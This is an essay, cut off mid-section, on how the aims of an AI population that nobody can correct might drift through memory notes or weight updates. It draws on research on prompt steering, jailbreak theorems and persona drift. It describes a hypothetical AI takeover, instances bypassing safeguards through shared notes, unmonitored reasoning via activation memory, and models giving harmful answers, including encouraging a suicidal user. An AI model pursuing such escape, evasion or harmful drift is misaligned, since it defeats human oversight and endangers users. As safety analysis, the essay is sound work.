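# Frozen weights, continual weight updates and how far the aims of an AI population can drift

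## Where an AI population's aims are stored and how they can change

Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent aims at across many situations. In a large language model, this change can be stored in the model's weights, or in the text it reads and the notes it keeps. Drift is mostly a practical nuisance in an assistant that its developers can correct. But if a large group of copies can't be corrected by anyone outside the group, where their aims are stored may determine how far those aims can drift.

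The model is an artificial neural network, a web of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences the other. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a lay account from January 2026, explains that the weights begin as random values and that training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. The model picks its words partly by chance, so after training the weights determine how likely each possible response to an input is.

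Developers normally freeze a model's weights, meaning they stop changing them, before they release it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies collect feedback and release new versions, but a conversation does not change the weights of the model the user is talking to.

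The context does change during a conversation. It is the text the model can read in one session, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier replies. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold a context of about 2 million tokens (word fragments), or some 25 novels. The context is lost when the session ends. An assistant that seems to remember a user from last month has a memory, a store outside the weights that it writes to and reads from across sessions. Transformer compares the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

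An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. A population is all the instances running at a given time, together with the memories they use. Instances with identical weights can behave differently because each has read different things.

### A population that nobody can reset

Suppose that many instances of one model come to hold power. They run ministries, banks, armies and the data centres that host them. No person, company or rival AI can retrain them, restore an earlier version or switch them off.

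This scenario is hypothetical. Computer Weekly reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged AI systems not yet capable of bringing about a loss of human control, and found too little evidence to tell when or how they might become so. That judgement predates the summer of 2026, and such judgements go out of date quickly. A report from the safety organisation Apollo Research found that some definitions of loss of control depend on whether humans can still reliably direct or oversee a system, and others on whether any clear path to regaining control remains. The scenario uses the second, more severe definition. Nobody has studied such a population. The relevant experiments mostly use small models with openly published weights in ordinary conversations, and applying their results to a population in power is entirely inference.

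At present, outside correction does much to limit drift. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in an essay on the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, imagine an agent with long-term memory whose attitudes shift over months of work until users notice strange new traits and the developers retrain it to correct them. The hypothesis is that a system that starts out with the aims its developers intended will generally lose them after enough successive modifications. They think this is probably false of current language-model agents and leave it open for stronger ones. But even a weak tendency to drift would matter more in the scenario, where developers have no chance to intervene.

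Whether drift would be bad depends on the aims a population starts with. If they are decent, there is reason to want them fixed. But a population whose aims were cruel and stayed fixed would be cruel for as long as it lasted, and drift might be the only hope of improvement.

Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* suggests that digital minds would be good at keeping their aims because, unlike humans, they might be able to copy themselves exactly and return to an earlier state. It also argues that drifting aims would eventually settle, as a golf ball eventually rolls into a hole, because preservation is a stable state. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly suggests that human values could persist if each generation passed them on perfectly to the next.

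In the Overcoming Bias post *On Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson allows that designers might build AIs that store their values in small, redundant modules insulated from changes elsewhere. He thinks such AIs would drift much less from internal causes and from their culture, though influence and competition would still change their values.

Present language models have no separate module for their aims. The Oxford piece stresses that the training which makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its skills, with nothing to keep the two apart. So the only sure way to freeze whatever aims the weights contain is to freeze all the weights, which also stops the model from learning anything new through weight updates. A population might freeze its own weights by keeping a master copy of the originals, running every instance from it and letting its members learn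 only through what they read and write. Would that limit drift in any way that mattered?

### Four levels of learning after release

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by where changes can be stored after release. The paper is about testing systems that keep learning after release (continual learning), but its classification is useful well beyond testing. It has a frozen baseline and three levels of continual learning.

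| Level | What can change | How long a change lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen system | Nothing; each query stands alone | There is no change |
| In-context | The text in the context | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | An external store of notes, files or saved memories | Across sessions, while the record remains |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions, until a later update or a restored copy overwrites it |

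Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen system" in a stricter sense than frozen weights. They count a chatbot that follows a conversation from one message to the next as in-context learning, even though its weights don't change. A system with frozen weights can therefore fall in any of the first three rows, and the systems now in wide use mostly fall in the second and third. Changing weights after release, in response to experience, is still largely limited to research.

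Let $z_{s,t}$ be the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, meaning everything it carries forward, including past inputs and outputs, memories and weights. The response to an input $x$ is a draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for all $s$ and $t$, so the same input always gives the same distribution of responses. At the other levels the state changes, so the distribution for the same input can change too.

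A procurement office run by the population illustrates the levels. One of its rules is to publish every contract and wait two days for objections before signing. After a few hundred contracts with no objections, an instance concludes that the wait is pointless.

In a frozen system, this conclusion is lost when the reply ends. The next contract arrives as a fresh query, and the chance that the model waits two days is the same as on the day of release. With in-context learning, the conclusion stays in the instance's context and may affect every later contract in that session. When the session closes, the rule regains its original influence.

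An instance with a memory store can write itself a note, such as "nobody ever objects, so skip the wait," and its later sessions will start with that note in the context. If only that instance uses the notes, only its own practice changes. If every instance in the office reads the same file, they may all change at once, without any change to the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that both storage-based and parameter-based learning can run separately for each user or centrally for all users.

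Suppose instead that the office regularly trains its model on records of its own work, and that the training rewards contracts signed quickly. The weights shift a little toward signing without waiting. The conclusion is no longer stored as text, so emptying the notes does not restore the wait. This can happen even if no instance ever drew the conclusion. The Oxford piece describes CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users as it works. Users sometimes push back when it refuses a request, and most of those who do are legitimate. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies them, it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

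There is strong pressure to move down the table, because an agent that cannot learn is a poor worker. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares such an agent to a person with severe anterograde amnesia, who keeps old skills but cannot form new memories and would be hard to employ for most knowledge work. A ruling population would presumably face the same pressure.

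Still, a written note does not always have an effect. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on realistic sequences of tasks and found that they often failed to reuse what they had learned. Dedicated memory systems did worse than leaving the earlier material in the context. A note's effect also depends on the weights that process it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an irrelevant stored note that Claude ignores but Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always brings up.

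*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and similar systems, describes a simple test for where a change is stored. The tester clears the context, removes the stored records or restores the old weights, and sees which of these makes the change go away. Outsiders who cannot run this test can sometimes still tell. In the comments under Herd's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern observed that ChatGPT's personalisation recalled a fact from another session either completely or not at all. That pattern suggests a lookup in a store, because training on recent chats should leave fuzzy, partial recall.

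The test also shows which changes are easy to undo. Anyone with access can delete a bad document, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove only a harmful pattern from the weights. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights is straightforward, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

### When a change counts as value drift

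The procurement office could have changed in three different ways. The instances may have come to believe that nobody reads the notices. They may have developed a habit of skipping the wait, but only on contracts. Or they may have come to care less about outside objections in general, so that they also cut short public hearings, ignore appeals and stop publishing budgets. Only this last change, if it persists, is value drift.

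One way to tell a changed belief from a changed aim is to give the instances evidence that people do read the notices. If they were skipping the wait only because they believed nobody read the notices, they should drop that belief and start waiting again. If they accept the evidence and still skip the wait, the belief wasn't the cause, and one then has to look at how they handle hearings and budgets to see how far the change extends.

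Pacchiardi and colleagues make a related distinction. They count propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, as part of its general profile, but keep factual knowledge separate because a memorised fact affects only particular situations. They also separate affordances, meaning the tools and permissions a system has. This last distinction matters a good deal for the scenario because instances that gain command of an army will do things they never did before, though their aims may be unchanged.

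The distinction between facts and propensities is harder to maintain. In Herd's best example, an agent thinks about what a person is, concludes that the concept includes some animals or some AIs, and stores that conclusion. Its stated values are still to "be helpful, harmless and honest to people", but they now apply very differently. Although only a belief has nominally changed, the change is lasting and affects all the agent's dealings with others, so it counts as value drift under the definition above, even though deleting one note might reverse it.

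Herd's agent got there by reflection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on an online forum, lists reflection as one of three routes by which goals could change after release. An agent that reflects may reinterpret its values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as a person with ordinary moral intuitions may become a utilitarian. Likely triggers include conflicting goals, situations that no instruction covers and new views about what exists. Until recently the results of such thinking were lost when the session ended, but an agent with memory can keep them. The second route is shared memory, which lets other instances inherit those results. The third is training on whatever the job happens to reward, without developers choosing the examples for their effect on character.

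### Bounded and readable changes

The same series, which opens with *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, adds two distinctions to the four levels. Updates are unbounded if they can move an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested before release, and bounded otherwise. Updates are legible if somebody can inspect them and see what the agent has learned. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

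Memory is usually bounded and readable and weight updates are usually neither, but there are important exceptions. The third post's main concern is updates that are both unbounded and unreadable. LoRA, a common training method, adds thin layers of new weights on top of a frozen base model, which Transformer compares to sticky notes in a cookbook. It works poorly when a model's skills have to change a lot, so an agent that learned only through such a layer would change its weights within fairly tight limits, though a limit on its skills may not limit its character. Developers can also set limits by rule, for instance by re-testing a model whenever it moves more than a fixed distance from the evaluated version. According to the third post, people may also learn to interpret some weight updates.

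Some AI systems store documents in memory as patterns of neural activation instead of words, which can make the memory unreadable. If those patterns correspond to a known text, they are easier to interpret than most of what goes on inside a model. But an agent that could write to and read from such a store without producing any words could reason at length without any monitor seeing it. Readable memory has a drawback too, because a personality that consists of text files is easy to copy and can spread to new instances without anyone stealing the weights.

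Both distinctions also depend on someone outside the population doing the reading and testing. In the scenario, outsiders may be able to read every note in the procurement office but have no way to act on what they find. That leaves only the population's own checks, and the instances that check the notes have the same weights as the instances that wrote them, so they may well share blind spots.

Fixed weights limit how far text memory can change an AI population's behaviour, but the limit may be loose. The store of notes can grow for years, and an instance that opens its session with a decade of them may behave very unlike the model its developers tested. While the weights are fixed, any change in behaviour from one year to the next has to come through the context, so the population can never behave in a way that no text could draw out of those weights. Within that limit, its likely behaviour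 depends on the notes that instances actually write for one another. Some sequence of words might turn a mild administrator into a tyrant, but the population might run for centuries without any instance writing it. In the procurement office, a note can obviously get an instance to skip a two-day wait, but it is uncertain whether instances left to themselves would write that note, trust it when they found it in the file, and go on to treat other people's safeguards the same way.

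## What a model with fixed weights can be made to do

A model's reachable set contains every behaviour that some context or memory can draw from one fixed set of weights. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $\mathcal{C}$ for all the texts that fit into the model's context. For each text $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$, the model has a distribution over possible responses, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$. The reachable set collects those distributions:

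$$R(\theta) = \{\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c) : c \in \mathcal{C} \,\}$$

A population that freezes $\theta$ and learns only by writing notes can't leave this set, because the notes and the current task together always form some text in $\mathcal{C}$. This is true of every model by definition, so it puts no limit on the set's size. A procurement model that ignored its context and approved every contract would have a reachable set with one member. A model that perfectly carried out whatever policy its notes described would have a reachable set with a member for every policy that anyone can write down, including murderous ones. Memory-only drift would stay inside the set in both cases, but for the second model that would not rule out any of these policies.

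An aim also involves more than one response. Some text might get an instance to skip the two-day wait on one contract. Value drift would require the same notes $m$ to change how instances handle contracts, hearings and appeals, so it depends on the whole function $x \mapsto p_\theta(\cdot \mid m, x)$, where $x$ is the task. Finding one text that gives the right response to every task is harder than finding a separate text for each. Several of the limits below come from that difficulty.

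### How far a ten-token prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tried to measure reachable sets using ideas from control theory, the engineering study of how inputs steer a system. They tested three early open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. For each of a set of short Wikipedia passages, they chose a target token and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token.

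When the target was the token that really came next, the search succeeded over 97% of the time on all three models. When it was one of the model's own 75 most likely continuations, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's full ranking of tokens by likelihood, the search still reached 46% of them on Falcon-7b. Among the targets it reached, unlikely tokens needed about as long a prompt as likely ones, so a low starting probability offered little protection.

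These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens, and a search can test only a tiny fraction of them. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what a prompt can do to a single attention layer, the part of a network through which words influence one another. If the passage alone puts the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of $k$ tokens can correct it. But the distance a prompt can correct grows in proportion to $k$, so the limit would hardly constrain a population whose notes fill a long context.

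The experiment is some way from producing anything like a character, because the outputs were single tokens and the search could use nonsense strings that no official would write in a file. It mainly shows that a model with fixed weights can be made to produce a much wider range of outputs than its ordinary behaviour would suggest.

Text probably can't produce every behavior that weight changes can. A context of 2 million tokens, with 65,536 choices for each token, allows about $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ different texts. A model with 7 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Many of those settings would produce almost identical behavior, so the comparison is only suggestive. Examining what a prompt does to a model is a better way to find out which behaviors text can't produce.

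### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, a paper from Google DeepMind, treat a prompt as evidence. Their account starts with training. A model sees sequences from many sources, which they call tasks, and each task $\tau$ has a prior weight $P(\tau)$, roughly how often training presents it. A network that predicts these sequences as well as possible, without knowing which task it faces, must behave like a Bayesian predictor:

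$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

Here $x_{<n}$ is the text so far and $x_n$ is the next token. The formula averages the predictions that each task would make, giving more weight to tasks that the text so far makes probable. A prompt $s$ enters through Bayes' rule, $P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$. It raises the weight of tasks that would have made $s$ likely and lowers the weight of the others. A prompt can't give weight to a task whose prior weight is zero or change what a given task predicts, but training can do both.

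If the target is a single task with a prior weight above zero, there is therefore always a prompt of ordinary tokens, possibly a long one, that moves nearly all the weight onto that task.

Prompting can fail if the target is a mixture of tasks, even when training covered every task in the mixture. Evidence in the prompt tends to concentrate probability on one task, and a mixture needs it to stay spread out. Prompting also fails if the target is a task with zero prior probability that calls for behaviour unlike anything in training. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training isn't new in this sense, provided that training covered the biases around it. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what would count as new for the largest models, because nobody has a list of the tasks in their training data.

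### Two coins

They tested the account on coin flips, where the ideal prediction is known exactly. They trained two kinds of small network, one of them a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each training sequence had 100 flips of a coin with a random bias, with all biases equally likely. The ideal predictor follows Laplace's rule, which says that after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

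Suppose the goal is to make this network act as a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Training covered this single task, so a prompt should work. By Laplace's rule, a prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads gives a prediction of 21/102, or about 0.206. A short prompt does worse. Six flips with one head give 2/8, or 0.25, and six flips with none give 1/8, or 0.125. Genewein and colleagues tried every possible prompt of six flips and found that even the best one fell short of the ideal.

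A soft prompt, which consists of six lists of numbers fed straight into the network in place of tokens, did work. Written notes can't contain a soft prompt, but a memory that stores patterns of neural activation could contain something similar, so it may give a population a larger reachable set than a folder of text files would. In one test, a soft prompt got a transformer with random, untrained weights to predict coin flips fairly well, although its performance fell off quickly on sequences longer than those used to tune the prompt.

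A different target is to predict repeated flips of a coin picked at random from two, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance. Before any flips, the right prediction for the chance of heads is 0.5. After ten heads in a row, the odds in favour of the 80% coin are $4^{10}$ to 1, more than a million to one, so the right prediction is about 0.80. The unprompted network predicts 11/12, or about 0.92, because it allows for every bias, including coins that almost always land heads.

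A prompt is a natural way to try to pull the network back. One containing two heads and two tails would make it more cautious. The table shows the chance of heads on the next flip, calculated using Bayes' rule and Laplace's rule.

| Flips seen after the prompt | Right answer for the mixture | No prompt | Prompt of two heads and two tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
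| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 40 heads | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The prompt nearly corrects the prediction after ten heads, but it makes the prediction after one head worse, and after forty heads the prediction is far off again. Other prompts have the same problem. A belief that starts with equal weight on every bias has a single peak after any sequence of flips, and that peak narrows as flips accumulate. The right belief has two separate peaks with nothing between them, which no sequence of flips can produce.

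In the experiments, no prompt of any kind reached the ideal on the two-coin target. Soft prompts helped but fell short, even after the team lengthened them from 6 to 25 vectors. Retraining all the weights reached the ideal, and so did adding LoRA layers to the transformer. But a network with retuned weights no longer predicts the original coins properly, so that ability is lost unless someone has kept a copy of the old weights.

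### How much the coin result carries over

The limit on mixtures depends on the prior the model learned in training. Genewein and colleagues note that if the prior consisted of just the two coins, the model would still give weight to both after a balanced prompt. They also construct an artificial predictor that treats its prompt as a program specifying which mixture to use, so a prompt can make it produce any mixture of coins. An idealised universal predictor, which covers every computable process, can approximate any computable target, though it may need very long prompts.

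A large language model is in some ways closer to these exceptions than to the coin network, because its training data contain instructions and worked probability problems. If its notes explained that the coin was one of two and how to update on the flips, it could presumably do the arithmetic and answer 0.80. So the coin result is a reason for caution about claiming that a fixed model can do anything with the right prompt, but it doesn't identify any aim that a language model could not adopt.

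A population can also get around this limit in a way that a single instance cannot. If the task is to produce flips rather than predict someone else's, half the instances could carry notes that make them act as the 20% coin and the other half notes for the 80% coin, so that together they would produce the mixture. By analogy, it may be hard to write one text that makes every instance lenient or severe in exactly the right proportion, but a government can easily have some lenient offices and some severe ones.

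The networks in these experiments were tiny. Large models may fall short of the Bayesian ideal because their training is imperfect or a prompt is unlike anything in their training data. Genewein and colleagues accept this, but argue that models should come closer to the ideal as they improve.

### Drawing out a rare behaviour

Evidence can overcome a very low prior probability, but not a prior of zero. Suppose that one coin in a thousand always lands tails and the rest are fair. If a coin is picked at random and flipped, each tails in a row doubles the odds that it is the biased one. After ten tails the odds are about even, and after twenty the probability is 99.9%.

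Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to bad behaviour. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The number $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything. After a prompt $s$, the odds on the ill-behaved part are

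$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A sentence that the ill-behaved part would be much more likely to produce raises these odds. If each sentence multiplies them by a factor of about $e^{\beta}$, they grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and a prompt of moderate length will overwhelm even a tiny $\alpha$. The theorem makes this precise. Let $\gamma$ be a negative number such that the ill-behaved part always scores $\gamma$ or lower on average. Then for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

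$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

For models in the LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. The ill-behaved part therefore starts with a weight between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the formula still gives a prompt of only two to seven sentences. Safety training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would lengthen the prompt by about one and a half sentences if $\beta$ is 5, and by about a third of a sentence if $\beta$ is 20.

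Other safeguards help only modestly in this model. A fixed opening instruction to behave well increases the length of the prompt needed to overcome it, in proportion to the instruction's own length. Drawing 100 replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence to the required length.

### What the theorem assumes

Wolf and colleagues' abstract states the result for any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of exhibiting, but the proof needs more than that. The weight $\alpha$ must be above zero, which is easy to grant because language models normally give at least a tiny probability to any string of words. The two parts must also stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, so that each new sentence adds evidence. The paper relaxes this second condition a little by allowing the difference between the parts to shrink slowly.

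The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the ill-behaved part of the model stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt. Cruel characters in human writing sometimes repent, and if some prompt could make that part behave well, the assumption as stated would not hold. The theorem also guarantees bad behaviour only in the next sentence, so a model could satisfy it by saying one nasty thing and then apologising.

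The experiments give the theorem some support outside its own assumptions. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part from a real model, so the team retrained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat as a stand-in, making it show a bad version of a trait such as agreeableness. They sampled text from the copy and fed it to the original as a prompt. Their fit predicted that about three sentences would be enough, and the original model's behaviour turned bad at roughly that length. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The change was incomplete, with some replies still containing attempts to avoid the bad behaviour.

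Safety training may have a drawback. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before it had learned from human ratings. Wolf and colleagues conjecture, without settling the question, that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so that a prompt can elicit it more efficiently.

These results concern prompts designed to do harm, but nobody in the procurement office need be trying to corrupt anyone. The same formula for the odds works in both directions, so every note that the well-behaved part would be more likely to write lowers the odds on the ill-behaved part. Wolf and colleagues found a version of this in conversations, where a model's own decent replies make it harder to corrupt, so the attacker has to write more. By extension, a large file of decent notes would protect a population that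 started out decent. If bad notes ever came to outweigh the good ones, the same mechanism would keep the population bad.

### Can a fixed model run any program?

People often argue that fixed weights set no real limit, because a fixed model with tools and storage can run any program. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved a version of this for Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. The model acts as a computer's processor, and an external store acts as its memory. In each cycle, simple software fetches a prompt from the store, passes it to the model, and reads the reply for instructions, such as which value to write and which prompt to fetch next.

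Schuurmans used this loop to simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program given enough time and storage. He chose one so small that the model has to handle only 29 different situations, and when he tested all 29, the model replied correctly each time. Without the external store, a model that reads only a bounded amount of text is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and it can't run some programs. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to a model with no external store, if it can write an unlimited chain of reasoning.

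These proofs don't enlarge the reachable set, because each of the 29 replies comes from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ for some short text $c$. The variety comes from the program in the store. Somebody could in principle load a complete simulation of a tyrant, and the model would carry it out one small step at a time, much as a clerk can work through a long calculation without knowing what it is for. The simulated tyrant's aims would be in the program, and the model's own dispositions would not change.

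The argument still matters a good deal for the scenario, because the population is more than its model. Its instances can write software that signs contracts, or train a second model with different weights and put it in charge of the ministries. Freezing the first model's weights would not prevent this, but it does affect whether instances would choose to write such software, since that choice is one of the model's responses.

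The proof also shows less about practice than the paper's title suggests. Schuurmans reported that the model's behaviour was brittle, that some other models failed, and that he had to engineer the prompts carefully. He could not get the model to follow if-then-else instructions reliably. Models have improved a lot since then, so those failures are probably out of date, and they don't affect the point that a program in storage can do things its processor was never trained to do.

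### A transformer that one prompt can turn into anything

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) also prove, in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, that prompts can make one fixed transformer imitate a wide range of functions. For any desired accuracy, there is a single transformer that can approximate every function whose output changes no faster than some fixed rate as the input changes, given the right soft prompt for each function.

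The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. It then numbers the functions and constructs a transformer that treats its prompt as the number of the function to use. The number of functions is enormous even in small cases. If the input and the output each consist of two numbers rounded to one of ten values, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so there are $100^{100}$, or $10^{200}$, functions. A prompt would need 200 decimal digits to specify one of them.

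This transformer is universal because its designers built every function into it. Nobody trains a language model that way, so the theorem shows only that the transformer design doesn't prevent universality. It gives no reason to think that a model trained on human text is universal.

Wang and colleagues also prove that prompting can fail on an ordinary transformer layer. For any single layer that meets some mild conditions, they construct two training examples that no prompt of any length can get the layer to reproduce both of. The examples share a word that the layer must treat in incompatible ways depending on what comes with it. A prompt adds its own influence to the processing of that word, and the influence that would correct one example pushes the other in the wrong direction. Changing the layer's weights solves the problem easily. In the team's experiments, the error stopped falling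 well above zero as the prompt got longer, while retraining brought it almost to zero.

Soft prompts can do everything that written prompts can, so the limit applies to notes as well. But it was proved only for one layer and exact answers. Language models have dozens of layers, and Wang and colleagues leave extending the construction to several layers for future work. They also proved a limit for deep networks in which each layer changes its input only gently. Such a network never gives two different inputs the same output, so a prompt of limited size can't teach it a task in which different inputs need the same answer. It is unclear how often real language models meet that condition.

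These results put ordinary models between the two extremes. A model with fixed weights can't do everything that a retrained model can, which is easiest to prove when one prompt has to work in several situations with conflicting demands. Nobody has shown that retraining can produce a worrying aim that a model with fixed weights can't be prompted to pursue.

### Many characters in one set of weights

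The aims that a model with fixed weights can be made to pursue probably depend most on its training text. Wolf and colleagues note that a language model reproduces the statistics of this text, which comes from many sources, some polite and others abusive. One can therefore regard the model as a mixture of characters, and a prompt as something that changes how much each character contributes to the output. As partial evidence, they found that the internal representations of LLaMA models fall into clusters that roughly separate good and bad versions of the same behaviour.

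Human writing includes conscientious officials as well as fanatics, tyrants and people who enjoy hurting others. If the mixture picture is roughly right, each of these is a single target with a weight above zero, which is the easy case in the Bayesian account. Further training can make the tyrant very unlikely, but a small weight only lengthens the prompt needed to make the model behave like him. No prompt could do so if the weight were exactly zero, but the usual ways of training a model to behave well don't guarantee that.

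Freezing the weights would probably rule out few of the aims that we have historical reasons to fear. It might rule out aims unlike anything in the training data, and this limit might matter if continued weight updates would otherwise lead a population toward goals that no human has ever had. But a population that drifted only as far as the aims of the worst human rulers would already do most of the damage, and it could do so with its original weights.

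The same reasoning applies to a population that starts out cruel. The human text its model was trained on also includes examples of mercy, and if kind characters have any probability at all in the model, some text could bring them out. A cruel population with frozen weights would therefore not necessarily stay cruel, but it would have to write that text itself or let someone else add it to its files.

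The likelihood of such texts turning up is an empirical question. It depends partly on how far ordinary conversation moves a model from its default persona, the character it shows when the context doesn't push it toward another. It also depends on whether a population that shares notes would come across dangerous texts by accident.

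## How far a single conversation moves a model's character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far ordinary conversation moves a model from its default persona. They studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's number of weights in billions.

The measurement uses a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process text. Activations change with what the model is reading and writing, while its weights stay the same. Earlier work had found that some character traits correspond to directions in activation space, and that a model's position along such a direction shows how strongly it is expressing the trait. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to being the default assistant.

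### Finding the default persona

The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and hive. A system prompt is an opening instruction that sets how a model should behave. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. One question was how it views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character should answer differently from an acerbic one.

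A second model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. For every role that came through in enough answers, the team averaged the activations over those answers to get a role vector. They did the same for answers under neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself", which gave a vector for the default persona. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is the difference between two averages:

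$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation of the default persona and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of all the vectors for fully played roles. If $h$ is the model's current activation, the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how close the model is to its default persona.

A separate analysis of how the role vectors differ from one another, which left out the default persona, gave nearly the same direction. The direction along which the roles differed most had consultants, reviewers and evaluators at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other, and the order of the roles was very similar in all three models. The default persona was almost at the consultants' end.

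Lu and colleagues also checked that the axis affects behaviour, by adding multiples of $v$ to the activations while a model was writing. Qwen, told to be a debugger and asked its name, normally replied that it was Qwen. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

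The axis seems to come largely from the original training text. Pushing two models that had not yet had assistant training toward the assistant end made their completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. This fits the view that a model is a mixture of human characters.

### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, the team had three stronger models take turns playing the user, in case one of them had odd habits. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI.

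In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in their normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved steadily toward the other end of the axis with all three simulated users, even though none of the users was trying to break the model.

The kind of message mattered more than the length of the conversation. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept a model in its default persona. Messages that disclosed emotional distress, demanded to know what being an AI feels like, or pressed the model to stop hedging about its own nature moved it away from that persona. The meaning of the latest user message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. So a model's position depends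 mostly on what it has just been asked, though each message also reflects the conversation before it.

Drift also made harmful answers more likely. The team opened conversations with one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But distance alone doesn't determine character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave many more harmful answers. Leaving the default persona makes a wider range of characters possible, including bad ones.

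The worst cases came from conversations that went wrong gradually. Qwen called a simulated user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Llama missed clear signs of suicidal intent in a simulated user who had become attached to it, and encouraged the user to leave the world behind.

Most work in the procurement office consists of bounded tasks, the kind that kept models in their default persona. An instance that hears appeals from desperate people, or discusses with other instances what they are and what they deserve, would face the conditions that caused drift. A ruling population would probably do a lot of both. Instances might also make each other drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of chatting with a copy of itself.

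### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift by stopping the projection from falling below a minimum $\tau$, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer they replaced the activation $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

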